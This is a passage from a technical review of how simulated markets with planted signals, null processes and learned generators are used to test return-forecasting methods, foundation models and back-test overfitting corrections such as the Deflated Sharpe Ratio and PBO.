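The predictable part of the move has a standard deviation of 1.38 units over 5 minutes and 1.50 over 30. Almost all of it arrives in the first few minutes, while the standard deviation of the whole move keeps growing, from 3.6 units to 10.6. Dividing the first standard deviation by the second gives the highest possible correlation between forecast and outcome, which is 0.38 at 5 minutes and 0.14 at 30. Upadhyay's oracle achieved rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.36 at 5 minutes and 0.13 to 0.15 at 30.

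The same calculation for weaker patterns gives the following limits.

| $d$ | Chance that a sign repeats | Highest R-squared, 5 minutes | Highest R-squared, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.10 | 60% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 70% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.30 | 80% | 14.6% | 2.0% |

Upadhyay counted a signal as detected only if the forecasts had a lower mean absolute error than the no-change forecast, a significantly lower squared error, and a significantly positive rank correlation with outcomes. He had planned to test values of $d$ up to 0.05, but the oracle failed even at that strength, so he extended the range to 0.3 and disclosed the change. Kronos, the foundation model trained on financial data, detected nothing in 20 attempts on the original range, which would look like evidence against it if the oracle had not failed there too.

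The next table shows how many of 11 simulated histories, each with 2,000 forecasts, led to a detection. TiRex and Chronos-2 are foundation models.

| Market, horizon and $d$ | Oracle | Ridge regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100, 5 minutes, 0.2 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasdaq-100, 5 minutes, 0.3 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| S&P 500, 5 minutes, 0.3 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasdaq-100, 30 minutes, 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

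With only 11 histories the counts are rough. Zero detections out of 11 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

The counts also understate the foundation models' performance at 5 minutes, because the models recovered part of the pattern without passing the test. With $d = 0.3$, the rank correlations of TiRex and Chronos-2 averaged 0.22 to 0.23, about two-thirds of the oracle's. Their absolute errors were 2% to 3% below those of the no-change forecast, compared with 7% to 9% for the oracle. They usually missed a detection because the squared-error comparison, the one with half the t-statistic, showed no significant improvement.

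At a 30-minute horizon, the models recovered almost none of the signal. Their rank correlation fell to 0.03, and their errors were 7% to 12% larger than those of the no-change forecast. A longer horizon makes forecasting harder even for the oracle, but it kept a correlation of about 0.14 and still detected the signal in most runs.

Ridge regression had an advantage because Upadhyay fitted it to series from the planted process. The foundation models received the latest 400 minutes of prices or returns but were not trained on the process. The comparison therefore shows that a simple model can learn this pattern from examples, but not that ridge regression learns it better than the foundation models would with the same training.

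### What the failure on real futures excludes

On real data from both futures markets, Upadhyay tested five foundation models with four kinds of input at four horizons from 5 to 120 minutes, for a total of 160 cases. He fixed the models and the scoring rules before opening the test data, which ran from January 2025 to April 2026 for one market and to May 2026 for the other. No model beat the no-change forecast in any case, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's error always lay entirely above that of the benchmark. On a later stretch from September and October 2026, the models failed in all 120 cases he ran.

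Much of the excess error came from forecasts that were too large. Upadhyay rescaled returns-based forecasts to fit development data from 2023 and 2024. The best rescaled forecasts had errors only 0.35% below the benchmark's, even though they were scored on the same outcomes used to fit the rescaling.

A model had to reduce the mean absolute error by at least 0.5% to count as better. For normally distributed returns, the ratio of the two errors is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, so a 0.5% reduction requires an R-squared of about 1%. The table of limits shows that even a perfect forecaster would fall just short of this on average for a pattern with $d = 0.1$ at 5 minutes or $d = 0.2$ at 30 minutes.

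Patterns this strong would be extraordinary. If all price moves were the same size and a trader could act on the $d = 0.1$ pattern every five minutes of a 6.5-hour trading day, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 13 before costs. The result on real futures therefore rules out patterns that hardly anyone would have expected, but not many weaker ones that would still be valuable to a trader.

At 5 minutes, the models had lower errors than the benchmark on data with a strong planted pattern ($d = 0.3$) but higher errors on real data, so real prices are very unlikely to contain a pattern of that kind and strength. At 30 minutes, the models missed even the strong planted pattern. Their failure on real 30-minute returns is therefore good evidence against using them unmodified for this task, but almost no evidence about whether those returns are predictable.

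Upadhyay found a similar limit when measuring profit. He tested a rule that trades in the direction of every forecast and closes the position at the end of the forecast period. In 60% of the Nasdaq cases and 29% of the S&P cases, the upper end of the confidence interval for profit per trade exceeded the trading cost, so the data cannot rule out that the rule is profitable in those cases.

### Other tests of foundation models on returns

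Several other groups have tested foundation models on returns, with mostly poor results. Upadhyay, Konat and Sarwas (2026) found that four such models did no better than a random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments.

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compares foundation models with neural networks trained on each share's own history. Both were used to forecast the daily returns of five large US companies up to 20 days ahead. Foundation models had the lowest error in eight of ten comparisons. But for Apple, JPMorgan and Meta, even the best model of either kind did worse than a forecast of zero return. Only two results were significantly better than that forecast, one for Amazon and one for Google.

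A model called Moirai reportedly cut the mean absolute error for Google by 23%, which would imply an R-squared of about 40% if returns were normally distributed. The same paper puts the typical R-squared for return forecasts below 1%, so a fault in the evaluation seems much more likely than a real improvement of that size. The significance tests also did not correct for picking the best model for each share.

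A real series known to be predictable can test a model in much the same way as a planted signal. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026), the models' forecasts of hourly US share returns were almost flat and ranked the shares poorly. Most of the problem disappeared when the same procedure was used to forecast trading volume for the same shares, so a basic software fault is unlikely. Flat forecasts alone don't show that a model has failed, because if the true R-squared is 0.1%, even the best forecasts vary only 3% as much as the returns do. The poor ranking is more worrying, though it could also mean that the returns were barely predictable.

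*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) examines whether training on financial data helps. The researchers forecast daily stock returns, and each day they bought the shares with the highest forecasts and bet against those with the lowest. The table gives results for US shares when the models were given the past 512 days of data. Chronos is a foundation model, and CatBoost is a program that combines decision trees.

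| Model | Out-of-sample R-squared | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos as released | −1.37% | 2.92 |
| Chronos with further training on financial data | −1.89% | at most 0.07 |
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 6.39 |

A smaller version of Chronos, trained from scratch on financial data alone, had a Sharpe ratio of 5.42. This fits the planted-signal experiment, in which the model with examples of the process did best, and suggests that these networks' design is not the main obstacle. Adding simulated series to the financial training data helped about as much as adding more financial series, so part of the benefit probably came from more varied examples.

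The ratios themselves are not achievable after trading costs, because the portfolios traded every day. At a cost of 0.4%, every version for which Rahimikia and colleagues reported net results lost money.

### Poor forecasts in a predictable market

Researchers can also use simulation to defend a predictor that has failed out of sample. The dividend-price ratio failed in this way when Welch and Goyal compared it with the historical average. In *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, Cochrane (2007) used simulation to ask how often such a failure would occur if returns were predictable.

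He simulated a market in which every movement of the dividend-price ratio reflects a change in expected returns. He set the ratio's correlation from one year to the next at 0.94, the estimate from US data for 1927 to 2004. Based on his figures, the ratio explains about 4% of the variance of yearly returns in this market. He ran the Welch and Goyal test on each simulated history from the 20th year onwards.

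The regression beat the historical average in only about 20% of the simulated histories. In 32% it did even worse than it had on real data, and this rose to 39% with the yearly correlation set to 0.99. So a poor out-of-sample result is quite normal even in a market built to be predictable.

This result differs from the simple formula for estimation error, which subtracts $1/T$ from the true R-squared and gives about +2% on average as $T$ grows from 20 to almost 80 years. The formula assumes that the predictor's later values resemble those in the fitting sample. With a yearly correlation of 0.94, however, the ratio takes 11 years to move halfway back to its average, so a sample of a few decades covers only part of its range. The estimated slope is also too high on average because of the bias from price jumps mentioned earlier.

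The simulation shows that this test has little power to distinguish a predictable market from an unpredictable one, since a poor result would be unsurprising in either. It does not show that returns are predictable. Cochrane accepts the practical part of Welch and Goyal's conclusion, that investors with a few decades of data probably cannot use such regressions to time the market.

Cochrane's positive evidence comes from a different simulation. For a high dividend-price ratio to come back down, future returns must be high or future dividends must grow slowly. A market with unpredictable returns must therefore have predictable dividend growth. Cochrane simulated such a market, and dividend growth was as hard to predict as in the real data in only 1% to 2% of the histories. This is much stronger evidence that returns are predictable than the return regression gives on its own, but it depends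 on how persistent the ratio is. In a closely related test based on long-run returns, the probability rises from about 2% to 7% when the ratio's correlation from one year to the next is 0.99. Both simulations also assume that the relationship stayed the same for almost 80 years.

*Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* takes up the same argument with an alternative measure based on investment performance. In its simulations, the measure averages zero when returns are unpredictable and is positive on average when they are predictable. By this measure, most of 46 well-known predictors would have been useful to investors. A positive average does not show how often the measure would detect a single useful predictor, which is again a question of power.

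### Known structure among hundreds of predictors

Machine-learning methods face the different problem of finding a few useful predictors among many useless ones. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2019), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, found large gains from trees and neural networks on real stock returns. They also ran the methods on simulated markets to check whether the methods could find structure they had built in.

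Each simulated market had 200 stocks, 180 months and up to 200 predictors. The researchers fitted the models on the first 60 months, tuned them on the next 60 and tested them on the last 60. In one version, returns were a linear function of just three predictors. In the other, returns depended on a square, a product and a sign of predictors, which a linear model cannot capture. The researchers set the strength of the signal so that the true R-squared was about 5%.

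The table shows average R-squared over 100 simulations with 200 predictors. The lasso is a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The oracle in this experiment uses only the terms that matter, but their coefficients still have to be estimated.

| Method | Linear, in-sample | Linear, held-out | Nonlinear, in-sample | Nonlinear, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all predictors | 8.2% | −1.4% | 4.4% | −7.8% |
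| Lasso | 6.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Random forest | 8.2% | 3.3% | 8.2% | 3.0% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 6.7% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Oracle | 6.2% | 5.5% | 5.9% | 5.4% |

In the linear market, the lasso and the neural network got 77% of the oracle's held-out score. In the nonlinear market, the lasso got 11% and the random forest got 56%. An analyst who tried only the lasso there would have concluded that returns were almost unpredictable.

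An in-sample score above the oracle's is a sign of overfitting, because the oracle uses only the terms that matter. The random forest has or ties for the highest in-sample score in both markets, and its score falls by more than half on held-out data.

In the linear market, the lasso's forecasts were close to the best available, even though most of the predictors it selected were irrelevant. It picked each of the three true predictors in 85% to 95% of simulations, and each of three closely related but redundant ones in 49% to 65%. Each of the remaining 194 had only about a 6% chance of selection, but together they added roughly 12 irrelevant predictors to a typical run. Reading the selected predictors as causes would therefore have been mostly wrong.

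These simulated markets favor machine learning because an R-squared of 5% is high for stock returns and the pattern never changes. The results show that trees and neural networks can find nonlinear structure under good conditions, but not how much of their advantage would remain if the signal were a tenth as strong.

### How many months a portfolio needs

Choosing a portfolio also depends on estimated parameters, and simulation can show how much historical data the estimates need. An investor who knew every asset's average return and all the covariances could calculate the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) compared portfolios based on estimates of these quantities with the simplest alternative, putting an equal share of the money into each asset.

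"Optimal Versus Naive Diversification" includes an example of how much a small estimation error can change a portfolio. Two assets both have an average return of 8%, a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's average return at 9% instead of 8%, the calculated portfolio has 635% of the money in the first asset and a short position of 535% in the second.

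They derived how long the estimation period must be before the calculated portfolio beats the equal split. Let $S_*$ be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the true best portfolio, $S_{ew}$ that of the equal split, $N$ the number of assets and $M$ the number of months. If the investor knows the covariances and estimates only the $N$ average returns, each estimate costs $1/M$, much as each coefficient did in the regression earlier. The calculated portfolio is better on average when

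$$S_*^2 - \frac NM > S_{ew}^2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad M > \frac{N}{S_*^2 - S_{ew}^2}.$$

With 25 assets and monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, chosen to match the US stock market, this takes about 3,100 months, or 257 years. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

DeMiguel and colleagues then simulated 24,000 months of returns from a market with a single common factor. Their oracle was a portfolio that used the true parameters. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios and how long an estimation period their full formula requires when the investor also estimates the covariances.

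| Assets | Oracle | Equal split | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 3,022 |
| 25 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 29,227 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 158,043 |

The last figure is more than 13,000 years. DeMiguel and colleagues present such numbers as a measure of how severe estimation error is, but the oracle's column suggests that the numbers are large because the equal split is already almost perfect in this market. With 50 assets, even an investor who knew every parameter would beat it by less than 0.01 in annual Sharpe ratio, so it hardly matters that an investor relying on estimates cannot.

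A second simulation supports this. DeMiguel and colleagues raised the average volatility specific to each asset from 20% a year to 75%, which made the equal split much worse. With ten assets, its annual Sharpe ratio fell to 0.29, while the oracle's stayed at 0.51, and the calculated portfolio beat the equal split with 360 months of data. With 25 assets, the calculated portfolio lost with 360 months of data but won with 6,000. With 50 assets, it lost even with 6,000 months. Portfolios based only on estimated covariances, without average returns, did far better. They beat the equal split in every case except with 50 assets and 120 months of data.

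## How well simulated data stands in for real markets

Tests on null markets and planted signals give clear results because the researcher wrote the process that generated the data. The results carry over to a real market only if the simulated data resembles real data in the respects that affect the method under test. Data can be generated more realistically, but the researcher then usually knows less about the process behind it.

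| Source of the data | What the researcher knows | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple equations | The whole process, including the best possible forecast | The equations include everything that matters to the method |
| Rearranged blocks of real returns | The real returns inside each block | History is representative, and no important pattern is longer than a block |
| Simulated traders | Each trader's rules, but not how predictable the resulting prices are | Real traders behave in a similar way |
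| Neural networks trained on real returns | The program, but no usable formula for the best forecast | The network learned the patterns that matter from a limited sample |

### Equations for volatility, regimes and jumps

The autoregressions used so far have constant volatility. In a GARCH(1,1) model, the type behind the clustered-volatility null market, volatility depends on recent moves:

$$r_t = \sqrt{h_t}\,z_t, \qquad h_t = \omega + \alpha r_{t-1}^2 + \beta h_{t-1}.$$

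Here $z_t$ is a standard normal shock and $h_t$ is the variance of day $t$'s return given the past. The long-run variance is $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta)$. Nikolopoulos uses $\alpha = 0.10$, $\beta = 0.85$ and an average volatility of 20% a year (1.26% a day). With these values, a 5% fall on a day of average volatility raises the next day's volatility to 1.98%, or about 31% a year. The extra variance then shrinks by 5% a day on average, so half of it is gone after about 14 days.

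A two-state switching model has a hidden state $s_t$ that usually stays the same from one day to the next:

$$r_t = m_{s_t} + \sigma_{s_t}\varepsilon_t, \qquad P(s_t = s_{t-1}) = p.$$

The switching-volatility null market described earlier is the case where both averages are zero, the volatilities are 10% and 30% a year, and $p$ is 0.98. To simulate a regime change in predictability, a researcher can replace $m_{s_t}$ with $\beta_{s_t}x_{t-1}$, where $x_{t-1}$ is a predictor and the slope $\beta_{s_t}$ is, say, 0.2 in one state and −0.2 in the other.

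Jump models add occasional large moves to ordinary noise. In a simple version, daily noise has a standard deviation of 1%, and each day has a 1% chance of an extra shock with a standard deviation of 5%.

### What real returns have in common

Researchers usually judge a simulator by whether it reproduces the statistical regularities of real returns, which they call stylized facts. The three most common are heavy tails, clustered volatility and almost no correlation between successive returns.

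Heavy tails mean that extreme returns are far more common than under a normal distribution. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026) uses a tail exponent of about three as its target, so a move twice as large is about eight times as rare. Under a normal distribution, a move of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. Clustered volatility means that large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction. The correlation between a return and later returns fades within minutes and is insignificant beyond about 20, according to *High-Quality Synthetic Financial Time-Series using a GAN-Diffusion Framework* (2026). Real markets also show the leverage effect, where volatility tends to rise after prices fall, and a link between high volatility and high trading volume.

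Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, measured several of these regularities for 433 US stocks over about 12 years. The table compares their median figures with the values the three models imply at the settings above. Excess kurtosis measures the weight of the tails and is zero for a normal distribution. The correlations for real stocks come from a curve Cetingoz and Lehalle fitted.

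| | Excess kurtosis | Correlation of squared returns, 1 day apart | Correlation of squared returns, 20 days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks | 11.8 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| GARCH(1,1) | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Two-state switching | 1.9 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Jumps | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models come close on clustering but have much thinner tails. The jump model matches the kurtosis but has no clustering. Researchers can combine these models, for example by adding jumps to a GARCH model. However, measured kurtosis is unstable, and the median for the same stocks was only 3.4 over the next two and a half years. With a tail exponent of three, the theoretical kurtosis is infinite, so the measured value depends on a few of the largest moves.

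These statistics don't show whether a simulator gets the predictable part of returns right. Suppose a researcher adds a correlation of 0.03 between each day's return and the next. A trader who knew about it could earn an annual Sharpe ratio of nearly 0.5 before costs, about as much as a passive share portfolio. But in 12 years of daily data, a correlation of 0.03 is less than two standard errors from zero, so the simulator would match real returns about equally well with or without it. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) notes that checks based on summary statistics can lose crucial information, and that there is no established way to measure how realistic an arbitrary feature of simulated data is.

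### Rearranging real returns

In *The Three Types of Backtests*, Joubert, Sestovic and colleagues (2024) distinguish walk-forward tests, resampling and Monte Carlo simulation, in which a model generates the data. Resampling does not require a model. In block resampling, a program picks random dates in the real history, copies a stretch of perhaps 63 days from each, and joins the stretches into a new history. If it copies all stocks for the same dates, the new history keeps the tails of their returns, their correlations with each other and any short-lived patterns, including ones nobody has noticed.

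The researcher does not know which of those patterns are real. If one was an accident of the original sample, every rearranged history repeats it, and a rule overfitted to it will usually do well on all of them. Resampling therefore shows how much a result varies with the order and mix of past events, but it cannot replace a market with a known signal. It also breaks patterns where the rearranged pieces join, so a rule that looks back 60 days will nearly always compare prices from two unrelated periods. The random-sign test described earlier also starts from real returns, but its correct answer is known.

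### A generator that lost the predictable part

Many learned generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs). One network turns random numbers into artificial returns, a second classifies returns as real or artificial, and training improves both. GANs can match the distribution of real returns more closely than simple equations do. In *Synthetic Financial Data Generation for Enhanced Financial Modelling* (2025), for example, a GAN for time series came closer to the distribution of S&P 500 returns than a GARCH-type model did.

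Cetingoz and Lehalle built a generator for their 433 stocks and then tested it with a trading strategy. Each day, the long-only version buys the 20% of stocks that did worst over the past few days. The long-short version also bets against the 20% that did best. The table gives median Sharpe ratios for the strategy using the past five days, with no trading costs.

| Version | Training data | Rearranged blocks | Learned generator | Later real data |
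|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-only | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Long-short | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The generator did reasonably well on the usual checks. For the median stock, the average loss on the worst 1% of days was 6.2%, compared with 6.8% in the training data. Volatility clustered, though less than in the training data. But the long-short strategy earned almost nothing on the generated returns, so anyone using them to tune a short-term reversal strategy would have concluded that such strategies make little money.

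Cetingoz and Lehalle explain that generators trained to match the overall distribution concentrate on the movements with the largest variance, such as those of the whole market. But a long-short portfolio cancels most of these movements and depends on the small differences between stocks. Their design probably made the problem worse, because it used GANs for 16 common factors and drew the rest of each stock's return independently every day, which rules out any reversal in that part.

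They chose independence over time because they saw little dependence in the data, but a strategy can work with extremely little. If a signal has a correlation of $\rho$ with the next day's return on each of $N$ stocks, and the stocks' returns are independent of each other, the combined Sharpe ratio is about $\rho\sqrt{252N}$ per year. With 433 stocks, a ratio of 0.75 requires a correlation of only 0.0023. Estimating that correlation from 12 years of data on a single stock gives a standard error eight times as large as the correlation itself.

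A researcher can measure a strategy's true Sharpe ratio in a learned market by running it on very long generated histories. The five-day long-short strategy had a true ratio of about 0.1. These measurements do not reveal the best attainable forecast, but they can be used to test the method. Cetingoz and Lehalle trained a second generator on 12 years of data from the first. If the method works, the second should roughly reproduce the first one's known Sharpe ratios. They conclude that it did so for short look-back periods but not for periods longer than a month. Even the short-period results were mixed, since the median Sharpe ratio at one day was 1.06 and the true value was 0.45. They present the test as a way to reject bad generators, since passing it would not prove that a generator resembles the market.

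Generating more data does not correct what a network failed to learn. Longer histories from this generator give a more precise estimate of its own figure, 0.1, but the figure for real stocks may differ. The generated data can also reproduce luck in the training data. An equally weighted portfolio of all the stocks had a Sharpe ratio of 1.08 in the training period and a median of 1.09 across 100 generated histories, because the generator used the training period's average returns. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio on later real data was 0.33.

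Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Realism*, tried to build the regularities into training by penalizing their GAN for mismatches in tails, volatility clustering, the leverage effect and the relationship between short-term and long-term volatility. They trained it on the Shanghai Composite, a Chinese share index, and back-tested a rule that bets on the direction of the past 60 days. The rule earned an implausible 2,000% a year or more on data from two ordinary GANs. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.97 on data from the new GAN, compared with 2.18 on the real index.

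Zhang and colleagues take this as a success, but other figures from the same back-test suggest that the generated series was unrealistic. The rule is always fully long or fully short, so its volatility should match that of the series. It was 9.4% a year on generated data and 15.2% on real data. Losses on the worst 5% of days started at 1.10% and averaged 2.23% on the real index, but started at 0.91% and averaged 0.92% on generated data. Even in a normal distribution, the average would be about a quarter larger than the starting loss, so the generated losses had almost no tail. Yet this GAN had the smallest error on the tail measure used in training. The 2.18 is also suspiciously high for such a simple rule over 20 years, so the back-test may contain an error.

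### Simulated traders

In an agent-based simulation, artificial traders submit orders and their trades set the price. Of the four approaches, this is the only one where prices can respond to the strategy being tested, so it could in principle show a pattern weakening as more money is traded on it.

Researchers cannot tell how predictable the prices will be just from knowing the traders' rules. A model may also match the regularities without having the right rules. *Simulation of Stylized Facts in Agent-Based Computational Economic Market Models* (2018) points out that a successful match shows which conditions are sufficient to produce a regularity, but not which are necessary. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) explains that several parameter settings of the same model can produce the same regularities. The model could respond quite differently to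 a new strategy under two such settings.

Some recent simulations use language models as traders, so even the rules the traders follow are uncertain. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems by keeping the news and each trader's portfolio fixed while describing the trader as increasingly cautious. Orders should have become smaller, but in five of six cases the average order grew at least once from one description to the next. In one case, it rose from 0.26% to 2.10% of the trader's wealth between the two most cautious descriptions. Each average covers only ten decisions, so some of these increases may be noise.

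One simulation system uses a language model only to interpret the news, once for each type of investor. Equations with an explicit risk setting then determine the orders. This gives a researcher better control over the simulated traders, but the researcher still has to run the simulation to measure how predictable the resulting prices are.

### Adding a break to an otherwise identical series

Equations remain the best choice for isolating a single cause. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) describe a program with 32 generators, including GARCH, regime switching and jumps. They work for Nixtla, which develops it. The program can add a sudden break to a series without changing the underlying series, because it draws the random numbers for the two separately. In many other programs, adding a break can change the later random draws, so a comparison of the series with and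 without the break also reflects differences in those draws.

One study tested three forecasting methods on artificial monthly series with seasonal patterns. Each series had 144 observations, and the methods forecast the last 18. A break raised or lowered the level of the series by three times its typical standard deviation. The first method repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. The second, AutoETS, fits an exponential smoothing model to the whole history, giving recent observations more weight. The third, NHITS, is a neural network that uses only the latest 18 observations as input.

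The table shows how much the break increased each method's error. The unit is the first method's average error on the past data. Without a break, the errors were 1.01, 0.81 and 0.72.

| When the break occurred | Same month last year | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
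| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

The first method's errors follow from its rule. Six months after a break, half of the past year's values are from the old level, and the method uses them for 12 of its 18 forecasts. One month after a break, it uses old values for 17 of the 18. The increases in error at six months and one month are almost exactly in the ratio 12 to 17. AutoETS had largely adapted after six months, but old breaks still increased its error slightly. NHITS was almost unaffected by breaks that were no longer in its 18-month window. Its figure for a break exactly 18 months earlier is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.23.

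These results are weak evidence of how quickly the same methods would adapt to a regime change in a market. A jump of three standard deviations in the level of a series is obvious within a few months, but a change in a predictor's slope can take many years to confirm, as in the earlier example. If a researcher used the same design with a change in slope, the differences between methods would probably be much harder to see.

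### Patterns the author left out

The most basic objection to simulated data is that it contains only what its author thought to include. Sprangers and colleagues encountered this problem in a separate experiment, in which they trained forecasting models on synthetic series and tested them on real series from the M4 forecasting competition. M4 is a general collection of series, so the experiment did not specifically test forecasts of market returns.

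The models trained for hourly data did badly. NHITS had errors 2.4 to 5.4 times as large as those from repeating the value from 24 hours earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical strength of the daily cycle was 0.92 in the real series and 0.03 in the synthetic ones. Adding time-of-day and day-of-week cycles to the synthetic series cut errors by 43% to 63% across two kinds of model and six lengths of history. The improved models' errors were still 1.3 to 2.5 times as large as those from the simple rule.

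The missing cycle was easy to find because it dominated the real data. But a predictable pattern in returns may explain less than 1% of their variance, so a simulator could leave out a real pattern, or add a false one, without any visible mismatch with market data.

A simulation can expose a fault in a forecasting procedure without reproducing every feature of real markets. If a procedure finds skill in pure noise, giving that noise realistic tails will not make the procedure sound. Success on simulated data is less likely to carry over to real markets. A method that recovers a stable linear pattern from normally distributed noise may fail when the noise has heavy tails or the slope changes, so researchers should add these features one at a time and report where the method stops working.

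### Simulations that favour their author's method

A simulation can also favour models that have the same form as the equation used to generate its data. A linear regression will do well on data from a linear equation, and in the simulated stock markets of Gu and colleagues, the lasso fell from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom when the true relationship became nonlinear. An author can make either a linear or a nonlinear model look best by reporting results from only one of two such markets.

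Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how easily this happens. They invented a method for predicting medical outcomes and expected it to do no better than the elastic net, an existing regression method with penalties on its coefficients. In a simulation they had planned and registered in advance, the two performed almost identically. They then changed the simulated data so that few variables mattered and one had a nonlinear effect, dropped the elastic net from the comparison, and reported only the favourable conditions. Each change would have been easy to justify in a paper, but together they made the invented method look better than its competitors.

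Pawel and colleagues recommend registering the design before running the simulation, sharing the code, and encouraging comparisons by researchers with no stake in the result. Sprangers and colleagues did part of this by writing down their expectations beforehand, though only in an internal document, and listing their departures from the plan. One departure changed the findings. They had planned ten runs to find out which families of generators affected accuracy, but decided before starting to use 20. Four families had an effect in both kinds of model with 20 runs, but only one did with ten.

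For a trading method, a fair comparison would include at least one process that suits each competitor, with an oracle for each process.

### Tuning a method to the simulator

Once a simulation becomes a standard test, developers can adjust their methods until they pass. The test data then becomes in-sample, just as held-out market data does after repeated use. Nikolopoulos acknowledges this risk for his five-market audit and argues that having to pass in several different markets makes this tuning harder. But a program that recognises artificial data and stops trading would still pass in all of them.

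As a further remedy, he proposes drawing each market's parameters at random. In the bid-ask market, for instance, $\theta$ could fall anywhere between −0.8 and −0.2 instead of always being −0.5. The auditor would publish some of the draws for developers to work with and keep others secret for the final test.

Suppose a developer's strategy fails in the bid-ask market because it profits from reversals in recorded returns. The developer then adds a rule that stops trading whenever the correlation between successive returns is below −0.3. In the standard market the correlation is −0.4, so the strategy stays in cash and passes. Across random draws, the correlation ranges from −0.49 to −0.19 and exceeds −0.3 in about 22% of them. An auditor with ten secret draws would have a 92% chance of including at least one in which the strategy still trades.

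Secret parameters do not help when the developer knows the general form of the market and can recognise it at any setting. An auditor can make this harder by mixing in unlabelled markets with planted signals, which a program that never trades will fail. The auditor also needs new secret draws for later rounds, because developers learn something about the old ones each time they find out whether a method passed.

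## Corrections for search, tested on simulated and real data

Analysts have several ways to correct a back-test for the search that produced it. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio needs only a few summary statistics about the trials. Other methods need the returns of every trial, and a held-out test needs data that the search never used.

### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

The best of many worthless rules has an expected score well above zero, so a winning rule should have to beat that score and not just zero. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this idea into a test that also allows for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. Let $x$ be the winner's Sharpe ratio per day, $T$ the number of days, $g$ the skewness of its returns and $k$ their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. The standard error $s$ of the winner's ratio and the Deflated Sharpe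 Ratio ($DSR$) are then

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1 - gx + (k-1)x^2/4}{T-1}}, \qquad DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{x - SR_0}{s}\right), \qquad SR_0 = \sqrt V\,E[\max\nolimits_N],$$

where $N$ is the number of trials, $V$ is the variance of their Sharpe ratios and $E[\max_N]$ is the expected largest of $N$ standard normal draws. Analysts usually require a value above 0.95.

*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) gives an example in which a language model searched for strategies in US shares on data from 2017 to 2021. The log recorded 102 trials, and the best had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69.

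1. For 102 trials, $E[\max_N]$ is 2.54.
2. The reported threshold of 1.21 implies that the trials' annual Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.477, since $0.477 \times 2.54 = 1.21$.
3. The winner beat the threshold by 0.48. Over five years the standard error is about 0.45, so its lead was 1.07 standard errors.
4. $\Phi(1.07)$ is 0.86, which falls short of 0.95.

The adjustment for non-normal returns matters little with daily data. A skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 would lower the result only to 0.84.

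The 0.86 is the chance of a score below 1.69 if the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were exactly 1.21, not the probability that the strategy has skill. This makes the test stricter than its 0.95 level suggests, because a strategy must score 1.645 standard errors above a figure that already allows for luck. If the trials are independent and worthless, the best of 100 passes in about 0.15% of searches, not 5%. With a true 5% error rate, the passing score for this search would have been about 1.57 instead of the 1.95 required by the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, and the strategy would have passed.

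The threshold also depends on which trials the analyst includes. Holding all the shares in equal amounts had a Sharpe ratio of 1.15 over the same years. This strategy scores 0.99 when treated as a single trial, but 0.45 when the threshold is based on the language model's 102 trials. The higher figure is more appropriate because the strategy did not come from that search.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

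Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the selection process rather than the winning strategy's score. They calculate their measure, known as PBO, as follows.

1. Put the returns of all the trials in a table with one column per trial, and cut the table by date into 16 equal blocks.
2. Take eight blocks as the selection half and leave the other eight as the test half.
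3. Find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio on the selection half.
4. Rank that trial against all the others on the test half.
5. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.

The PBO is the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median trial on the test half. If every trial is worthless and returns are independent over time, this happens in half of the splits on average.

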